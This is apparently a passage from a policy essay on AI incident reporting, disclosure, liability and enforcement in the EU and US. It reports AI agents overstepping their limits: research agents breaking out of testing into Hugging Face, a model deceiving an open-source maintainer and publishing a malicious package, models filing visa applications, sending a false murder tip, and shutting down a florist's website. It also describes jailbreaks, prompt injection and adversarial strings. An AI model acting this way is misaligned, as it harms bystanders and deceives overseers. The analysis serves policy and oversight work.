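The Future of Life Institute's bill would exempt deployers from its strict liability. If an agent built on a Chinese model caused a catastrophe in Ohio, victims would have a strict liability claim against a developer they could not reach, and would have to prove negligence or a defect to recover from the American company that chose the model. The bill could also push companies towards foreign models, because an American developer would have to allow for the risk of a catastrophe before releasing its weights, while a Chinese competitor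 could largely ignore that risk. The House chairmen, by contrast, want an American open-weight model good enough to replace the Chinese ones.

It would be better to hold a company liable for defects in a foreign model it builds into its product when the model's developer is out of reach. The company cannot repair the model, but it can choose a different one or insist on a supplier that accepts responsibility. It has to choose early. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

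Such a rule would not help where there is no such company. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Nobody had sold the attacker a product. Even with an unrestricted right to sue, the banks would have had to pursue an anonymous criminal, the developers of a free tool, or a company in China.

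## Duties to disclose vulnerabilities and report incidents

The South Korean banks may never find anyone to sue, but a prompt account of the attack could still help the next bank defend itself. Laws on disclosure try to get such information to people who can use it. They contain three duties that are easy to confuse:

- A company accepts reports of flaws from outsiders, such as a student who finds a hole in its app.
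- It tells the authorities about serious flaws and incidents.
- It tells its users, other people affected, or the public.

The student's report to the company lets it repair the app. A report to an authority lets it warn other companies with the same problem, and a notice to a user lets her change her password. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, the security scholar Jason Healey (2026) argues more generally that policymakers should tie each reporting rule to a public purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for frontier developers, likewise warns that rules that fail to distinguish between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are likely to serve each purpose badly.

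### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time. It usually goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and looks up the maker's security contact.
2. She sends a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw.
3. The maker reproduces it and judges how serious it is.
4. The two agree on a publication date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.
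5. The maker or another authorised body assigns the flaw a public identifier.
6. The maker releases a fix, and both sides publish.

If the maker ignores her, the researcher can publish anyway, and most makers would rather avoid that.

The usual identifier for a software vulnerability is a CVE number, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list that MITRE runs. The Log4j flaw, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. A hospital's security team can use the number to check whether the flaw in the news is the one its supplier has just fixed.

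Log4j also shows how the duties can conflict. An employee of Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw privately to the program's volunteers on 24 November 2021, as coordinated disclosure requires. Details became public on 9 December, before most users had a fix. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not promptly reported the flaw to them. Security researchers generally want as few people as possible to know about a flaw until it is fixed, while authorities want to know early.

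The disclosure process also depends on protecting researchers. Testing someone else's system without permission can be a crime, even if the tester means to help. Many companies therefore promise not to sue researchers who follow stated rules, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main hacking statute. These protections are weaker than a law because a company can change its policy, and the department's instruction does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits.

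### Europe's 24-hour warning

The Cyber Resilience Act imposes all three duties. Manufacturers have had to report to the authorities since 11 September 2026, but they do not need a coordinated disclosure policy or a contact address for outsiders until December 2027.

The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out two triggers for reporting. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that a malicious actor is already using. The second is an incident with a severe impact on the security of the product itself, for instance on the confidentiality of its data.

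If the maker of a baby monitor learns that hackers are exploiting a flaw in the device, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours. Once it has a fix, it has 14 days to send a final report. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

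The maker files each report once, on a platform that ENISA runs. A national response team receives it and passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. National teams also share some of the information with the authorities that enforce the Act. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes a basic first version of the platform. Companies type each notification into a web form in English, and the platform can't yet take voluntary reports of near misses. Open-source stewards do not have to report until 11 December 2027.

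In 2023, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against an earlier draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rule. They feared that a government list of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers and tempt intelligence agencies. The final Act partly meets that concern. In exceptional circumstances, the national response team that first receives a report can delay sharing it with the other teams, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at first sees only part of it. The EU adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025, which require cybersecurity grounds. The exception reduces the number of officials who know about an unrepaired flaw, but the maker must still warn the first team within 24 hours.

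### The four cases under the European rule

Whether the Act covers a model depends first on how the customer reaches it. The Act applies to a product and to any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to work. A chatbot app on a phone is a product, so the Act also covers the servers that run its model. The same chatbot used only through a web browser is probably an online service outside the Act. This distinction is odd because the model is equally dangerous either way. The Product Liability Directive covers the chatbot in both cases.

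Case A, where a thief downloads other customers' conversations, involves an actively exploited vulnerability if the chatbot comes as an app. If it is only a website, the Act probably requires no report. European data protection law would still normally require the company to tell the privacy regulator about the leak within 72 hours.

The fraudster in case B is certainly malicious and has found a way around the model's refusals, but he has not broken into anyone's system or damaged the chatbot. A regulator would have to treat the refusal as a security function of the product, which seems a stretch. Prompt injection is a stronger candidate, because an attacker can use it to steal confidential data.

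Case C triggers neither rule, because nobody attacked the shop's agent and its security was intact while it shut down the florist's website. In case D, the developer has nothing to report under the Act because it has not put the model on the market.

In Case D, OpenAI's agents exploited two weak points in Hugging Face's code. A manufacturer whose product suffered a similar attack would also have to decide whether an agent acting on nobody's orders is a "malicious actor". It could avoid the question by reporting the attack as a severe incident, which does not require malice.

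The deadline for the final report on an exploited vulnerability also fits models badly, because it runs from the day a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so the report might never be due if regulators waited for one. They could sensibly treat a new filter as a mitigating measure. The one-month deadline for severe incidents is simpler because it does not depend on a fix.

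### Reporting laws written for AI

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that leads to death or injury; loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; and harm from a "catastrophic risk". In California, that term means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The statute also includes a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if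 it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth kind can give the state a warning before someone is hurt or a disaster occurs. It is also narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived OpenAI itself. In the AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 deceived an open-source project's maintainer, not its own developer. Cases A, B and C would not qualify either. This is a poor result for a law that, as Ziosi et al. explain in their Carnegie study, is meant to generate evidence about AI risks.

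One reason may be that legislators were thinking about products already in use. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts". But the law also addresses unreleased models. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. Officials might have learned from such a summary that OpenAI had a research model with dangerous hacking skills, but the summary would not have had to mention a particular break-in.

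Members of the public can also report incidents. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, according to the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it. The florist could report her loss to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office would not have to review her report, and her loss would not meet the definition.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar trigger but gives developers 72 hours. New York and Illinois both borrow California's description of the danger, a model that carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight. They also share its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. The three laws are therefore likely to miss many of the same events.

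The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of incidents. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. The first report is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The code's examples of a cybersecurity breach include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters.

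A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the five-day category well. Its developer could object that a research model it never planned to sell is not on the European market, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and customers were using that model. But a lost week at a small shop like the florist's would probably not count as serious harm to property.

### The White House demands immediate disclosure

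In early October 2026, Anthropic told the US government that a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's real website. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that doing so "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the full statement.

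Read literally, this covers all four cases and much else, since the statement did not define an incident. It named no office to receive the reports and, as Curi and colleagues pointed out, mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement. It was more specific about Anthropic, which had to be open with the organisations involved and the public, and to help anyone harmed.

A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published a more careful document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is voluntary, but its definitions are the best any government has produced for case C and case D. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. Such an incident can happen in development, testing or use, and counts even if nobody outside is affected.

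The shop never told its agent to leave other people's programs alone, but that limit was surely implicit, so case C qualifies as a control incident. Case D also qualifies, but case A does not, because a thief caused it. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Case B does not qualify because the fraudster asked for the emails. The agencies also exclude actions caused mainly by prompt injection, because they treat the attacker's hidden text as an instruction.

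The document sensibly has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. It also recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. These practices are better for people who don't use the product than the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires a manufacturer to inform its users. The florist does not use the shop's agent, so only a duty to affected parties would help her.

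| Rule | What triggers a report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A malicious actor exploits a flaw, or an incident severely affects the product's security | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe, or a model's deception of its developer that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours |
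| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Super Intelligence Force | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately |

The deadlines in the table matter less than they seem to, because they generally run from when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the Philadelphia police in early October. Even if Anthropic had told the police within an hour of discovering it, they would still have waited about two months, so better monitoring would have saved far more time than a shorter deadline. At OpenAI, by contrast, one team had noticed forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in, and a duty to report near misses might have made its warning harder to overlook.

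It is also unclear who should report in case C. The shop knows that its agent stopped a program, and the developer may have the logs, but neither necessarily knows about the florist's lost sales. A NIST workshop examined this problem, among others, in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. It would be reasonable for deployers to report to the developer and the developer to report to the authorities, because only the developer can see that the same thing has happened to forty other customers.

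If customers give a model's agents 100 million tasks a day and one in a million goes wrong, the developer would have 100 incidents to report every day. To limit the number of reports, the Frontier Model Forum would reserve formal reporting for serious events and leave near misses to voluntary channels. The argument is sound, although the Forum's members would benefit from having less to report. But rare, minor failures can reveal a pattern that voluntary reporting could miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that insurers can use incident reports to estimate risks. Developers could report each serious incident individually and give monthly totals for the rest, which would be enough to calculate a rate.

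### When a report becomes evidence

A candid report helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident, and, as Hoefer observes, it also helps a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew. If a candid report raises a victim's chance of winning a $20 million claim from 10% to 50%, it adds $8 million to the developer's expected damages. A developer that cared only about money would therefore write as vague a report as the law allowed.

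The Super Intelligence Force seems to have accepted part of this argument. At a White House meeting on 12 November, its officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. They suggested that older enforcement standards could deter companies from sharing information. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) attributes this account to an unnamed official and calls the advice a reversal of the administration's earlier position. If agencies follow the advice, a company will have less to fear from regulators, but the $8 million will remain because victims can still sue.

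California instead offers companies confidentiality by exempting incident reports from its public-records law and publishing only an anonymised yearly summary. Companies can then report more candidly, but victims may never learn what happened to them.

A 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure strikes a better balance. It keeps incident reports out of court but leaves victims free to obtain the logs, emails and other records on which a company based them. The same rule would work for AI developers if they also had to tell victims that an AI agent was involved. A hospital hit by ransomware knows that it has been attacked, but a florist whose website was taken down by an agent might think it had simply crashed and never ask for the logs.

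Aviation goes further for near misses. An American pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days normally escapes a penalty, unless the mistake involved an accident or a crime. This is an easy concession because nobody has been hurt or is waiting for compensation. Legislators could offer AI developers the same terms for control incidents that harmed no one outside the company, but they should be more cautious about doing so for an episode like Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI, which reached outsiders' systems.

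### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Developers also learn about flaws from people who don't work for them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI lags well behind software in handling such reports. It proposes that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. It also proposes that developers run disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action and cover more than security, and that someone build a system to send each report to every company it concerns.

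A developer that cannot reproduce a model's occasional failure might dismiss an accurate report of it. A useful report therefore has to give the model's version, the instructions and software used with it, the number of attempts and failures, and a full log. A CVE number identifies a flaw in particular versions of a program, and an equivalent for a model would also need to record how often the failure occurs and in what setting.

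Legal protection matters more to researchers testing hosted models than to those testing most other products. A router's maker cannot easily stop a researcher from buying one and taking it apart, but a developer that hosts its model can close a researcher's account if her tests break its terms of use. Longpre's proposal addresses this loss of access, since a promise not to sue would be of little use to a researcher who could no longer test the model.

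Researchers also use models to look for flaws in other software, and state laws do not protect that work. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the researcher-advocacy project Disclose.io, examined ten frontier AI bills, four of them now law, in seven states. The bills do not make researchers liable for anything, but they also lack a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised research that uses a frontier model.

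The likely harm to security research is indirect. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, including those from a tester whom a bank has hired to probe its defences. Michigan's bill is among the broadest because it covers cyberattacks merely "assisted by" a model. Connecticut's law is the most carefully worded, defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes the bank's tester. Disclose.io admits that the effect on research is an inference, and that developers were refusing such requests before any of these bills existed. Even so, other states could easily copy Connecticut's wording.

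Protection for researchers should also have limits. Researchers who want to know whether an agent will shut down a stranger's website must not test this on a real stranger's website. The AI Security Institute was testing in good faith when Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project. The rule should protect researchers who experiment on their own accounts and machines, and leave outsiders free to claim compensation for any harm.

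### Disclosure without a patch

Most software disclosure ends with a fix, but disclosure of a flaw in an AI model may not. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, eventually began to output text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT later began to refuse such requests, but this blocked only one way of extracting the memorised text.

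Disclosure can reduce harm even if the flaw remains. A shop that learns its agent sometimes stops other people's programs can revoke the agent's permission to do so the same day. An insurer can raise its premium, and other developers can test their own models for the same tendency. In later lawsuits, a developer that has published a description of the problem will find it hard to claim that the next accident was unforeseeable.

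The usual argument for secrecy, that a description helps imitators, applies fully to prompts that anyone can copy. If a newspaper prints the exact story that gets a model to write fraudulent emails, fraudsters can use it that day. For such prompts, it makes sense to give developers and authorities the full text but tell the public only what kind of prompt it is and how often it works.

The argument is much weaker for case C. A criminal gains little from learning that an agent sometimes shuts down a neighbour's website by accident, since he could tell an agent to do it. Developers therefore have less reason to conceal misbehaviour than to conceal a software vulnerability, at least once they have stopped the incident and closed any security holes it exposed. The exception is misbehaviour that an attacker could provoke.

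Disclosure is harder when several companies' models share a flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open models to find apparently meaningless strings that made a model comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and sometimes on Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing. If they had told only one, the others would have learned of the problem when the public did. The same could happen with misbehaviour like Mythos 5's, which Järviniemi and colleagues also found in other companies' models.

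When a software flaw affects several makers, the established practice is to ask a neutral coordinator to alert them all at once. Frontier developers have a partial version of this. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement through which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety, and it was unclear how much the companies used it. It would probably not cover an agent that takes down florists' websites, or any developer that has not signed.

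A public coordinator could reach more companies, much as Europe's new reporting platform passes one manufacturer's report to response teams in several countries. It would still struggle with open-weight models, because nobody has a complete list of who has downloaded one. The only way to warn all of them is to publish the warning, which fraudsters will also read.

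## Enforcement by regulators, courts and buyers

A developer that hides an incident loses nothing unless someone finds out and can penalize it. Victims often can't win damages, either because they never learn that a model harmed them or because the law doesn't compensate their kind of loss. Regulators can act without a lawsuit from victims, and governments can also use their purchasing power. Governments have tried both approaches with software makers for years, with uneven results.

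### Fines and recalls for software makers

Martin reports that under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for manufacturers with turnover above €600 million. Fines of this size apply to breaches of the security requirements and of a manufacturer's main duties, including the duty to report. Lesser breaches carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, and misleading the authorities carries fines of up to €5 million or 1%.

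No manufacturer has paid such a fine yet, because the Act's article on penalties applies only from 11 December 2027. A company that failed to report an exploited flaw in October 2026 broke the law but did not risk a fine under the Act.

Authorities will also be able to order a manufacturer to withdraw a product, which stops further sales, or to recall it from customers. They will be able to do this even if the product meets every requirement but still poses a significant security risk. A precedent dates from 2019, when Icelandic authorities ordered a recall of the Safe-KID-One, a children's watch with a satellite tracker. Strangers could send the watch commands over the internet, find out where the child was and make the watch call them.

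Britain already has a narrower law of this type. Since 2024 its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has set basic requirements for consumer smart devices, such as a ban on giving every unit the same easily guessed password. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, and regulators can order a recall. Martin reports that ministers are likely to consider extending the Act when they consult on insecure technology in 2027.

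The United States has no such statute for software in general, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied on a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

In 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, which had advertised its routers and cameras as secure. According to the FTC, the camera software contained a hard-coded login with "guest" as both the username and the password. A judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone the flaws had hurt, but let it pursue most of the advertising claims. D-Link settled in 2019. It paid no fine but agreed to run a security programme and let outside assessors inspect it every two years for ten years.

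That outcome is typical, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it. The fine can then be large. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The orders also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out one against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required "reasonable" data security without defining it. An order requiring a developer to make its models behave reasonably would probably fail for the same reason, but an order to keep hacking tests off the internet would not.

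The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried a more ambitious case in October 2023, when it sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, over the breach that had let hackers into federal agencies. It argued that the company had misled investors about its security and that poor security was also a failure of the company's accounting controls. In July 2024 a judge rejected the accounting argument and dismissed most of the case, but allowed a fraud claim about a statement on SolarWinds' website to proceed. The statement described strong password and access rules that the company allegedly did not follow. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025, and SolarWinds paid nothing. The agency had more success with four other companies, which together paid about $7 million in 2024 to settle charges that they had understated how badly the same breach had affected them.

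The American agencies have therefore mostly punished companies for what they said about their security. This works reasonably well in case A, where a thief downloads other customers' conversations, because nearly every chatbot company promises to protect its customers' data. It works less well when an agent misbehaves, because a developer that openly admits its agents sometimes interfere with other people's programs has not deceived anyone, even if the florist loses her website. The FTC would instead have to show that selling such an agent is unfair, which means weighing her injury against the agent's benefits to everyone else.

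The FTC has also become more cautious about AI. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews, arguing that Rytr supplied the means to deceive. That is close to case B, where a model writes a fraudster's emails. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, under new leadership and after the White House had asked it to review cases that might hold back AI.

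### What a government can demand as a customer

A government that buys software can sue when a supplier lies to it. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who reveals the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds.

In July 2025, Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses while claiming that the software met recognised standards. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. The Justice Department took the position that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. This is an advantage over a private lawsuit, which has to wait for an injury.

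The False Claims Act's reward for whistleblowers would be useful against frontier developers, whose staff often learn of problems first. One of OpenAI's teams noticed forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had promised a federal customer that its tests were isolated, an employee would have had a financial reason to tell the government that they were not. But the Act protects public money, not bystanders, and sometimes there is little money to protect. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered federal agencies their products for $1, and damages of three times that amount would not deter a developer.

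The Biden administration required software vendors to sign security statements, which made such suits easier because a vendor that had signed a false statement could not claim it had made no promise. The budget director cancelled the requirement in January 2026, so the government lost this advantage except where an individual agency still asks for a statement.

Another strength of purchasing conditions is that a customer can buy elsewhere without having to show that a company broke a rule, as a regulator usually must. A government could refuse to buy from any developer that runs hacking exercises without monitoring, even if the tested model will never be sold. That would cover case D, where harm occurs during internal testing, without a new statute. The threat is weaker when only a few companies make the most capable models and the government wants all of them.

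Private buyers do less to protect people outside the contract. A bank buying an AI agent will insist on protection for its own data and money. A small shop lacks the bargaining power to negotiate with the agent's supplier, and has little reason to pay extra for an agent that treats outsiders better.

### Penalties in the AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York penalize companies for breaching these requirements, and harming somebody is not itself a violation in either state. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. New York's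 maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act allows larger fines. It can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, and 3% of that is about $390 million.

| Law | Largest fine | For a company with $13 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | $325 million |
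| UK smart device law | £10 million or 4% of revenue | $520 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $390 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 40 minutes' revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | About 40 minutes' revenue, then two hours' |

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so a 3% fine would be about $12 billion if the Commission may count the whole group's revenue.

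A small fine can be enough to make a developer take a cheap precaution. Suppose a monitor for internal tests costs $50,000 a year to run, and leaving it off carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100,000, so running the monitor is cheaper. But if safety required a three-month delay that cost $1 billion, even a guaranteed fine of $390 million would not persuade a developer that cared only about profit to wait.

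In this example, California can fine the developer for leaving a monitor off only if the developer's own framework promised to run it, so a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to promise less. The FTC's rule against deception creates the same incentive. Minimum standards set by government would avoid this problem, but the California law has none.

### The European inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

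The European Commission's AI Office is the first regulator to use an AI law against the companies behind the 2026 incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), it decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

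The Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could open in December, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the decision may slip into January. The press has called this an investigation, but so far it has consisted of questions and answers.

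The AI Office has stronger powers in reserve. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company for breaking its duties under the AI Act, giving a misleading answer or refusing access. The Cyber Resilience Act gives authorities similar powers over products such as baby monitors, but those products can be examined without the prompting needed to find out what an AI model contains.

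*The EU's AI rules face their first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers incidents in which models escape from a test environment. The companies can cite an article that excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, the Commission can cite another article that requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale and use.

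The Commission's position seems stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, than for the research model that was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. If the exclusion covers the research model, the AI Act's 3% fine would not apply to the clearest example of case D so far.

### Hacking crimes require intent

The American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers unintended damage, but the access must still be intentional. Britain's Computer Misuse Act likewise requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised.

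The thief in case A and the fraudster in case B meant to commit crimes, so ordinary criminal law applies to them. In case C the shopkeeper wanted a faster website and did not know the agent would touch the florist's program. In case D the engineers wanted a test result. An American company can be guilty of a crime through the acts and intentions of its employees, but a model is not an employee, and the law does not recognise it as a person capable of intent.

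Prosecutors could try to prove wilful blindness, meaning that someone strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. The early warning at OpenAI would be their best evidence. But an engineer who knows that a test has internet access does not necessarily suspect that the model is about to break into another company, and carelessness is not enough to prove wilful blindness.

Senator Josh Hawley says his bill would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes, according to Roll Call. The part about users changes little, since using an agent to commit a crime is already a crime. A company could be convicted over an incident like OpenAI's only if Congress allowed people to be punished for a crime they did not intend.

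In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, over a rat infestation in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had not intended the violation and had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to fix the problem and had not done so. He was fined $250. The case is a fair precedent for holding executives responsible for dangerous conditions they could have prevented. But it gives little support for imprisoning AI executives, because preventing harm from frontier AI is less well understood than keeping rats out of a warehouse.

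Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking prosecutions could fail for lack of intent, but that state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could already hold AI companies to account, because the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. The history of tort law gives him some support, since judges extended liability to carmakers in 1916 without a statute on cars.

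Some legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Eastland also quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who said it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, but his statement does not give the department a statute to use.

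Ohm and the sceptics disagree less than they appear to. Ohm also asked Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would hardly be necessary if the old principles were already sufficient. The flexibility he praises also takes time. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a tort case can take several years or even decades from filing to final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then, leaving other companies no precedent to follow.

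### Withdrawing a model through export controls

The strongest action any government took against a frontier model in 2026 relied on foreign trade law. On 12 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and saying that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing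 system in practice.

In June 2024 the Commerce Department set a partial precedent in software when it used a different national security power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky's American customers had about three months to find a replacement before updates stopped. Customers of a hosted model may get no notice, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. Withdrawal is therefore a more effective remedy for hosted models than for boxed products, but it is also harsher for a hospital that has built its appointment system on the model.

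Export controls are fast and do not require proof that anyone has been harmed, but they are a bad way to run a safety policy. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review, so a company that disagrees can do little except negotiate. Other developers learn almost nothing about what to change, because officials need not explain their reasons publicly as a court would. The legal basis for the controls is the movement of technology to foreigners, which has no connection with whether an AI agent respects other people's websites.

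The administration has also relied on pressure with no clear legal basis. Roll Call reports that AI executives signed a White House commitment to controls and audits in late September, and that Trump called the commitment "morally binding". The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason to comply, but would have less under a president who cared less about safety.

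### Why penalties may come too late

Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish three ways to make a developer careful. Regulators can require precautions in advance or punish a company that skips them, and courts can order compensation once someone is hurt. They favour regulation if governments have to choose, and treat lawsuits as a supplement.

Part of the reasoning is that money cannot repair some harms. A payment can replace the florist's lost trade fairly well, but it cannot undo the harm if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, or if thieves copy a model's parameters and publish them. In such cases a penalty works only if the prospect of it changes the developer's behaviour beforehand, and a company that could never pay for the disaster has too little reason to change. Some harms also have no obvious claimant. If models flood an election with false stories, few voters could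 show an injury that a court would compensate.

The argument is stronger when harm can occur before a model's release. Two years before the Hugging Face incident, the same article described a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as part of an assessment. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. A rule that applies only from release would not prevent this, and a lawsuit would begin only after the machines had failed.

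In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for mandatory standards set by the government rather than by companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups also asked for independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

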